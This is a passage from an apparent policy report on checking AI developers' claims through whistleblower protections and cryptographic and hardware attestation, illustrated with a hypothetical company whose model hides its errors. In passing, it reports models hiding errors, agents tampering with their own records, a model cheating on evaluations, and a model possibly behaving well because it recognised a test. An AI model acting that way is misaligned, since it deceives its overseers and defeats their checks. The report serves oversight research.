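Whistleblowing can deter companies from committing fraud, an effect that counts of exposed frauds miss. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) estimated this effect for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for disabled people and those over 65. For four groups of successful whistleblower suits, each about one kind of suspicious billing, it compared spending on that kind of care with spending on similar care that the suits didn't affect. Medicare saved an estimated $18.9 billion over five years, about ten times the $1.9 billion that the defendants paid in settlements.

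Leder-Luis chose some of the largest successful cases, so a typical suit probably saves much less. But his estimate leaves out any savings from doctors and hospitals that became more careful about other kinds of billing. The effects of a suit are also unusually easy to measure in Medicare, because every payment leaves a record. If a warning at Ostler made other developers check whether their models hide errors, no comparable record would show it.

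### Making other disclosures more believable

Employees can also make a company's disclosures more credible without reporting anything. If Ostler gives METR a false error rate, anyone on Ostler's safety team could contradict the figure. Ostler has to consider this before deciding whether to lie, which gives readers of METR's report a reason to trust the figure. The fraud studies did not measure this effect, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning about incentives.

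Suppose n employees know a company's statement is false, and each would independently tell the reviewer with probability q. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a team of six, each with a 5% chance of telling the reviewer, this is 26%. Strong legal protection that raised each person's chance to 20% would raise it to 74%. If 100 people knew, it would be over 99% even at 5% each. A lie that many employees can recognise is therefore very risky for the company, even if each of them is unlikely to tell the reviewer.

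In the earlier example, when companies cut the bad news from half of the reports of serious problems, the share of reassuring reports that were wrong rose from 5% to 13%. Deceiving the reviewer in as many cases would have the same effect. The share would fall to 11% if insiders exposed 26% of these deceptions, and to 7% if they exposed 74%. Companies that expected exposure might not attempt the deception, which would return the share to 5% without any whistleblowing.

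Employees who could disclose a problem may also make outside reviewers more candid. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came out some other way. A reviewer who depends on a company for access has a similar reason to keep quiet, but less of one if an employee knows what she saw and might reveal that she left it out.

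All of this assumes that employees know what the company told the reviewer. An Ostler executive could send METR the error rate without showing it to the safety team, so the engineer couldn't contradict it. METR could guard against this by reading the company's main factual claims to the staff who produced the data. The calculation also assumes that team members decide independently whether to speak up. If all six follow their leader, the chance that somebody speaks up falls from 74% to 20%.

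Employees also need someone they can safely tell, and American law generally doesn't protect them for talking to METR, an outside reviewer. The company must also believe that they might speak. Jeffrey Wigand's lifelong NDA, for instance, may have made his former chief executive think it was safe to deny to Congress that nicotine was addictive. Finally, the reviewer must be free to publish a correction, or the public won't benefit from it.

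Some companies in Dyck and colleagues' sample may have admitted a fraud because a whistleblower was about to expose it. This is the nearest thing to direct evidence that companies are more honest when their employees know the truth, but it shows at most that an imminent threat of exposure can force a confession. When no employee contradicts a reassuring report about an AI company, their silence is evidence that the report is accurate only if they could have spoken safely.

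### What carries over to AI

The finding that applies best to AI companies is that employees see evidence in the course of their work. Ostler's engineers read its logs every day, which no regulator does. But very few people at an AI company may understand the most worrying evidence. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed in Dyck and colleagues' sample, the whistleblower did not come forward by name. Staying anonymous is much harder for one of six specialists than for one of several hundred people in a hospital's billing department.

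AI employees may also have far more to lose. The expected reward of $140,000 under the False Claims Act is about a fourteenth of the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked. A law can stop a company from cancelling an employee's equity, but it can't stop the equity from losing value when bad news comes out. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, share prices fell by 20% on average in the two days around the exposure of a fraud. An engineer with $2 million in equity would lose $400,000 in a similar fall, even if her employer didn't retaliate. Investors might care less about a safety problem than about fraud, but then the warning would also put less pressure on the company.

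Fraud cases also concern money that somebody has already taken, so rewards can come from what is recovered, and a court can eventually decide whether the whistleblower was right. Many AI risks are lawful and may never lead to harm, so there may be nothing to recover and no verdict. Ostler might fall under the False Claims Act if it sold its model to a federal agency and knowingly lied about its reliability to get paid. The Act would not apply if Ostler had sold the model only to private customers, however badly the model behaved.

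Officials would also find AI evidence harder to interpret. An investigator can compare a Medicare bill with the patient's medical records, but a thousand transcripts of hidden errors don't show how common the errors are unless the investigator also knows the total number of tasks. Even in fraud cases, which are more familiar, the Justice Department usually takes about two years to investigate a whistleblower's suit, and the suit stays secret in the meantime. Ostler could release and replace several models in those two years.

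The record of whistleblowing on fraud gives good reason to expect that insiders at AI companies would reveal a skipped test or a false figure if they were protected and well paid for doing so, but it offers little guidance on whether officials could use a warning that the next model will be dangerous.

### Mistaken and self-interested reports

Some whistleblowers are wrong, and some want money or revenge. Dey and colleagues take the low settlement rate to mean that most False Claims Act suits lack merit or strong enough evidence. The system has several safeguards. Whistleblowers must have a lawyer, and a lawyer paid only for winning has good reason to turn away a weak case. The law also bars suits that copy an earlier suit or repeat what is already public. Because the suit starts out secret, the government can check the claims before they damage the company's reputation.

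The SEC filters reports partly by deciding whom to pay. In fiscal 2025 it refused awards to 275 people and barred five from the programme for repeatedly making frivolous claims. It also reduced four awards because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it, and eight because the whistleblower had unreasonably delayed reporting. An AI reward programme could also reduce awards for delay, to discourage employees from letting a problem grow before they report it.

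Companies prefer to hear about a problem before the government does, and sometimes they deserve to. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) reported in an earlier version of their study that only half of whistleblowers had gone to their employer first. Whistleblowers were less likely to do so at badly governed companies, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. A recipient shouldn't treat an employee's decision to bypass her managers as a sign of bad faith.

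An office that received reports about AI would have an advantage over the SEC because frontier developers employ relatively few people. It could confirm in confidence that a whistleblower worked for the company she described, and give such reports priority. That would make it much harder for two people to swamp the office with thousands of messages, though some insiders would refuse to identify themselves even to an official.

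The office should then ask what the reporter saw herself and where the company keeps the record. If Ostler's engineer said the fix had failed, an official with the power to demand evidence could run the repaired model on 500 randomly chosen tasks and count the errors it hid. The engineer's motives would hardly matter, because the test would give the same result whether she was worried about customers or angry about a missed promotion.

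Asking Ostler about the fix could also expose her, because so few people know about it. The official could instead request test results for several kinds of failure at once, including hidden errors.

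## Cryptographic and hardware attestation

An official who tests Ostler's repaired model on 500 tasks still has to take Ostler's word that its customers use the same model. Attestation can establish facts like this without revealing the model. The main tools are hash commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware. With these tools, outsiders still have to trust something, but they depend less on what the company tells them.

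### Committing to records

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, often 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. A company can therefore publish a file's hash today, keep the file secret, and reveal it next year. Anyone can then check whether the revealed file matches the published hash. Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment, because the company can no longer change the file without getting caught.

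A hash conceals a file only if nobody can guess what the file contains. If a company published the hash of a file that held only the word "yes" or "no", a rival could hash both words and see which one matched. Adding a long, secret random number to the file before hashing it prevents this.

Ostler could commit to a million logs with one string by building a Merkle tree. It would hash each log, join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until, after 20 rounds, only one hash, called the root, was left. To reveal one log later, Ostler would hand over the log and the 20 hashes (640 bytes) needed to recompute the root. An auditor could then confirm that the log belonged to the original million without seeing any of the others.

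### What 300 random logs can show

Suppose Ostler publishes its root in March, and in June an auditor picks 300 of the million logs at random. If Ostler has altered 1% of the logs since March, each pick has a 99% chance of being unaltered. The chance that all 300 are unaltered is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of catching Ostler. She must choose the logs after Ostler publishes the root, and she should treat any log that Ostler can't produce as altered.

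| Logs altered after the commitment | Chance that 300 checks catch at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (10%) | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 10,000 (1%) | 95% | 299 |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 10 (0.001%) | 0.3% | About 259,000 |

An auditor who checks a company's records at random would almost certainly detect large-scale rewriting but miss ten damning transcripts that had been doctored. An engineer who could lawfully identify those transcripts would help the auditor more than 250,000 random checks.

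If Ostler falsifies logs before publishing the root, they will pass every check, so the timing of the commitment matters more than the sample size. If Ostler's servers published a new root every hour, the company would have at most an hour to falsify each log, probably before anyone knew the log would be embarrassing. Frequent commitments would also help against a model that tampers with its own records, as OpenAI's agents tried to do during the Hugging Face hack.

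Ostler could also leave a log out of the tree. If Ostler gave customers a receipt for each task, they could catch some omissions by demanding proof that the task's log was among the million. But nobody outside Ostler would hold receipts for the tasks that its own staff gave the model.

### Proving which model replied

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A common illustration uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend who thinks they look the same. He holds the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and brings them out again. You then tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical you could only guess, and you would guess right 20 times in a row less than once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is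 red.

For an AI model, the statement is that a particular reply came from running particular weights on a particular prompt. The company first commits to the weights, then expresses the arithmetic behind the reply as equations that all hold only if every step was correct. It encodes the numbers so that any single error spreads across much of the encoded version, commits to that version, and reveals its values at a limited number of random points. This avoids checking every equation directly, which would take far too long and expose the weights.

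Spot checks work much better here than on Ostler's logs because one false step in the arithmetic affects a large share of the places a checker might look, while ten doctored logs affect only ten places in a million. A hash of the company's commitment determines which points are opened, so the company can't choose convenient ones. The company also mixes in random numbers so that the opened points reveal nothing about the weights.

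Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a working prototype called FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL in Switzerland, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, rather than on Claude. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main costs:

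- Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests.
- One H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, can prove about 110 tokens a second.
- The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds.
- Proving a reply takes about 72 times as much chip time as producing it, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

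This is a big improvement. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put the overhead of the best zero-knowledge methods at thousands of times, citing a 2024 result, though the two figures come from tests on different models and equipment. But FlashProve can handle only 1,024 tokens per request (Razzaq, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, 2026), or roughly 750 words, which is far shorter than many of the transcripts in METR's Hugging Face investigation. It could therefore cover a short answer to a customer, but not the long tasks on which Ostler's model hides most of its errors.

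A company could prove only a sample of its replies. FlashProve generates its proofs after the model has answered, so Ostler could commit to all its replies each day and let an auditor pick one in a thousand for proof. At 72 times the normal cost, the proofs would add about 7% to the computing bill for all those replies. If Ostler had secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of them, the auditor would have a 95% chance of catching it after about 300 proofs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies random checks to the computation itself. The company commits to the intermediate results in a Merkle tree and opens a few of them, which cuts the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. One check gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof, but repeated checks make cheating harder to hide.

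Auditors would benefit most from a proof that the public is using the same model they tested. Huawei's oversight board had a similar problem with source code. If METR received proofs tied to a published commitment during its tests, and customers later received proofs tied to the same commitment, Ostler could not secretly swap the model in between. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, this looks feasible with current methods. It would also help developers notice if an insider or a hacker had tampered with a deployed model.

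Outsiders must still trust the hash function and the software that checks the proofs. FlashProve's designers used computer-checked mathematics to show that their protocol accepts only true statements, but Pogorelec reports that they don't guarantee that their paper, the formal protocol and the running code match. Anthropic published the code, so anyone can look for discrepancies. Outsiders could not do the same for a rival system from the start-up Attestable, which announced a speed of 53 tokens a second for a smaller model. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, as of 12 August outsiders had no way to re-run Attestable's tests, and the company had not said what kind of proof it used.

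A proof about the model also doesn't cover the software around it. Ostler could keep serving the tested model but remove a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and every proof about the weights would remain valid.

### Chips that sign for what they ran

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a sealed area inside a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that, in principle, even the computer's owner can't read or interfere with it. When a program starts in the enclave, the chip hashes the program and signs the hash with its own secret key. An outsider can use the manufacturer's public key to check that the signature came from a genuine chip. She can then compare the signed hash with the hash of a program she has read, and if they match, she knows the enclave is running that program.

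This lets two parties who distrust each other run a test together. Ostler and its reviewer could do it as follows:

1. They agree on a program that will run the test and count how often the model hides an error.
2. The program starts in an enclave and creates a fresh encryption key. The chip signs the program's hash together with the public half of that key.
3. Both sides check the signature. Ostler then encrypts its model's weights so that only the enclave can read them, and the reviewer does the same with her 500 tasks.
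4. The program decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the count.
5. The chip signs a statement that ties the count to the hashes of the model, the tasks and the program.

The reviewer never sees the weights. Ostler can't train its next model to pass the tasks because it never sees them. A count between 0 and 500 can reveal at most nine bits of information about the model, while the weights of a model as large as Maverick, stored at four bits per parameter, contain about 1.6 trillion bits.

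This is a clear improvement on a promise to delete the test questions, which is what evaluators have usually had to accept. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly. But an enclave that released only a score would have hidden GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating from METR, so evaluators should at least see the model's answers. If the tasks stay secret, Ostler's engineers also can't point out a badly designed one.

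### From five rows of data to a commercial model

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tested a secure enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, the test used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a biology dataset in place of real secrets. The process took 28 minutes, of which the computer needed only 71 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though nothing confidential was at stake. Negotiations over a confidential model would probably take much longer.

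Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a more complete system in *Attestable Audits*. It publishes each signed result in a public log, and users can later check that the model answering them received a particular score. Even the auditor's program can stay hidden from the company, and it runs in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can't tamper with the rest of the enclave.

Their prototype was slow and expensive because its enclave could not use a graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an ordinary graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times appears to leave out the enclave itself, which roughly doubled the price. Enclaves on newer graphics chips are far cheaper, and Trask and colleagues put the slowdown on an H100 at under 5%.

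Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model answered 51% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 59% for the original. Their enclave can sign a statement that it made the compressed model from the original, but this doesn't prove that the two are equally safe.

Google DeepMind ran the first trial in which both the company and the evaluators had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the trial in August. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the Singapore AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with its own unreleased prompts, and AVERI, an auditing non-profit, used prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Neither evaluator could see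 the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

The trial is good evidence that a company's lawyers and security staff can accept such an arrangement, but it provides little evidence about the safety of Google's most capable models, because Flash-Lite was a small, older model that the public could already use. The enclave was also in Google's cloud, so Google owned the machines that were supposed to keep the evaluators' prompts secret from it.

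Enclaves may also allow deeper research than question-and-answer tests. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave computing, worked with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on a system that lets an auditor record a model's internal activity, and even alter it, without taking the weights away. Controls on what leaves the enclave are essential because these recordings reveal much more about a model than a score does. NIST, the US federal standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data, which may lead to voluntary standards.

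### When the suspect owns the machine

Users of an enclave have to trust the chip maker, which controls the keys behind every signature. They must also trust that the chip has no exploitable flaws, though researchers keep finding them. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that infer secrets from a chip's behaviour, interrupt a program at damaging moments or give a processor false information about where its memory is. Attackers with physical access to the machine have the best chance of success, and Nvidia's protections for the H100 do not cover sophisticated physical attacks, as noze notes.

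Trask and colleagues' claim that nobody needs to trust the company hosting the enclave now looks too optimistic, especially if the host is the company under examination. A broken enclave could leak the evaluator's questions or sign a false result that looks exactly like a true one. Ostler could reduce the risk by using a data centre that neither side controls, with cameras and seals on the machines.

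Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers so that readers can choose which signature to trust. This makes a false result harder to pass off, but it also puts secrets at greater risk, because an attacker can steal them by breaking any one of the chips.

| Tool | What it can establish | What outsiders must still trust | Current cost |
|---|---|---|---|
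| Hash commitment | Nobody has changed a record since the company committed to it | The record was true and complete at that time | Negligible |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model produced a given reply | The hash function and the checking software | 72 to 94 times normal chip time with FlashProve |
| Secure enclave | A known program ran on known inputs | The chip maker, the program and whoever can touch the machine | Under 5% of speed on an H100; about 48 times the price in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype |

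### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

Arms-control scientists have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead, so that a country can't dismantle dummies and keep its weapons. But the radiation from a warhead reveals a lot about its design, which the owner will not share with a rival.

One solution is an information barrier. A detector measures the object inside a sealed system, a computer compares the readings with agreed thresholds, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed this idea in the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to put material from dismantled weapons under international inspection. The light would turn green if, for example, a container held more than a minimum mass of weapons-grade plutonium.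 In a related demonstration in 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors a system that measured a plutonium component from a real weapon. The initiative produced prototypes and draft legal terms, but neither country submitted material for inspection under it.

With both information barriers and secure enclaves, the owner of the secrets worries that the device will leak them, and the inspector worries that somebody has rigged it to give a passing result. One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. AI evaluators could apply the same idea by buying some of their chips from ordinary suppliers without saying what the chips are for.

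Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify a warhead without a computer in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). The inspector sends a beam of neutrons through the object and into detectors behind it. Suppose the two sides agree that every detector should finish on a count of 1,000. The owner knows that a genuine warhead would add about 300 to one detector and 700 to another, so it secretly preloads them with about 700 and 300. If the warhead is genuine, both finish near 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the design. If it is a fake, some detectors will probably finish too high or too low. The preloaded counts include the same random scatter as a real measurement, so the scatter doesn't reveal anything about the design either.

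The owner could cheat by choosing preloads that suit a fake. To guard against this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the suspect object and which on a genuine reference warhead. The owner can cheat undetected only by guessing the inspector's choice, which happens half the time. The chance of guessing correctly in five rounds out of five is about 3%. The colour-blind friend's hidden swaps work the same way.

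The 2014 paper tested the method in computer simulations. In 2016 a team including Glaser and Goldston demonstrated it physically with arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. No treaty has used the method or required inspectors to confirm by any other means that an object is a genuine warhead.

Treaties have relied on simpler checks. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used neutron detectors to distinguish a banned three-warhead Soviet missile from a permitted single-warhead one. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, they counted covered objects on missiles and used neutron detectors to confirm that items declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear. Governments mostly limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large and easy to count.

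The history suggests that a protocol can be ready long before governments want it. It also shows that verification depends heavily on the reference object. Inspectors might pick a reference warhead at random from a deployed missile, since a country would be unlikely to put dummies on the missiles that defend it. AI has no equivalent, because a reviewer could not compare Ostler's model with one that everybody accepts as safe. No such model exists.

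### What a valid proof leaves open

Cryptography does not make a weak test better at detecting problems. Suppose Ostler publishes a valid proof that its model hid no errors in 500 tasks. The tasks might all be short, while most concealment happens on long ones. The model might also have recognised the test and behaved well for that reason, as GPT-5.5 may have done in Apollo's experiment.

A proof about one model also cannot show that the company has no others, and Brundage warns that a developer could deceptively choose which model to show its auditors. Completeness is even harder to establish for models than for logs, because a company that wants to hide a model will not make a cryptographic commitment to it.

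Attestation would have helped the public little in the most worrying cases of 2026. Anthropic's logs of its models' break-ins were genuine, but nobody had read them. Requiring a proof that Anthropic had added up its staff survey correctly would have caught the miscounted answer but not the survey's weak design.

### Accounting for every chip

People who work on these tools mostly accept that attestation can't show whether a test is any good. They argue that experts can debate a test's quality more productively once they no longer have to debate whether the company ran it honestly. That is a fair reply when the test program is public and only the questions and weights are secret, but it is weaker when the test itself is secret, because experts then have little to examine.

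One proposal for detecting hidden models is to verify how a company uses its computers instead of verifying one model at a time. Training or running a powerful model takes many specialised chips, which are easier to count than files. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests attaching recording devices to the network cables in a data centre. The devices would cryptographically commit to the traffic as it passed, and inspectors would later pick random samples and re-run the work on isolated machines to check that the chips had run only approved models. If the declared work accounted for nearly everything the chips had done, they would have had little capacity left for a secret model.

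When an inspector re-runs a company's computation on a different chip, the results may not match exactly even if the company is honest, because chips round numbers slightly differently. A dishonest company could previously blame any mismatch on this rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce the rounding exactly, so a company can no longer use it as an excuse.

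This approach works well against hidden models in data centres that inspectors know about, but it doesn't help with data centres they have never heard of. It would also require companies or governments to install monitoring equipment throughout some of the most valuable buildings in the world, which they have little reason to do without a law or a treaty.

Brundage would fill the gap by tracking supplies of computing power and paying whistleblowers anywhere in the world who expose false claims, for example by revealing a secret data centre built from smuggled chips. Commitments would help those whistleblowers. If Ostler had signed and published a dated list of the hashes of all its models, an engineer who knew of another model would need to show only that it existed and its hash was not on the list. Ostler could not add the model afterwards and claim that it had always been listed.
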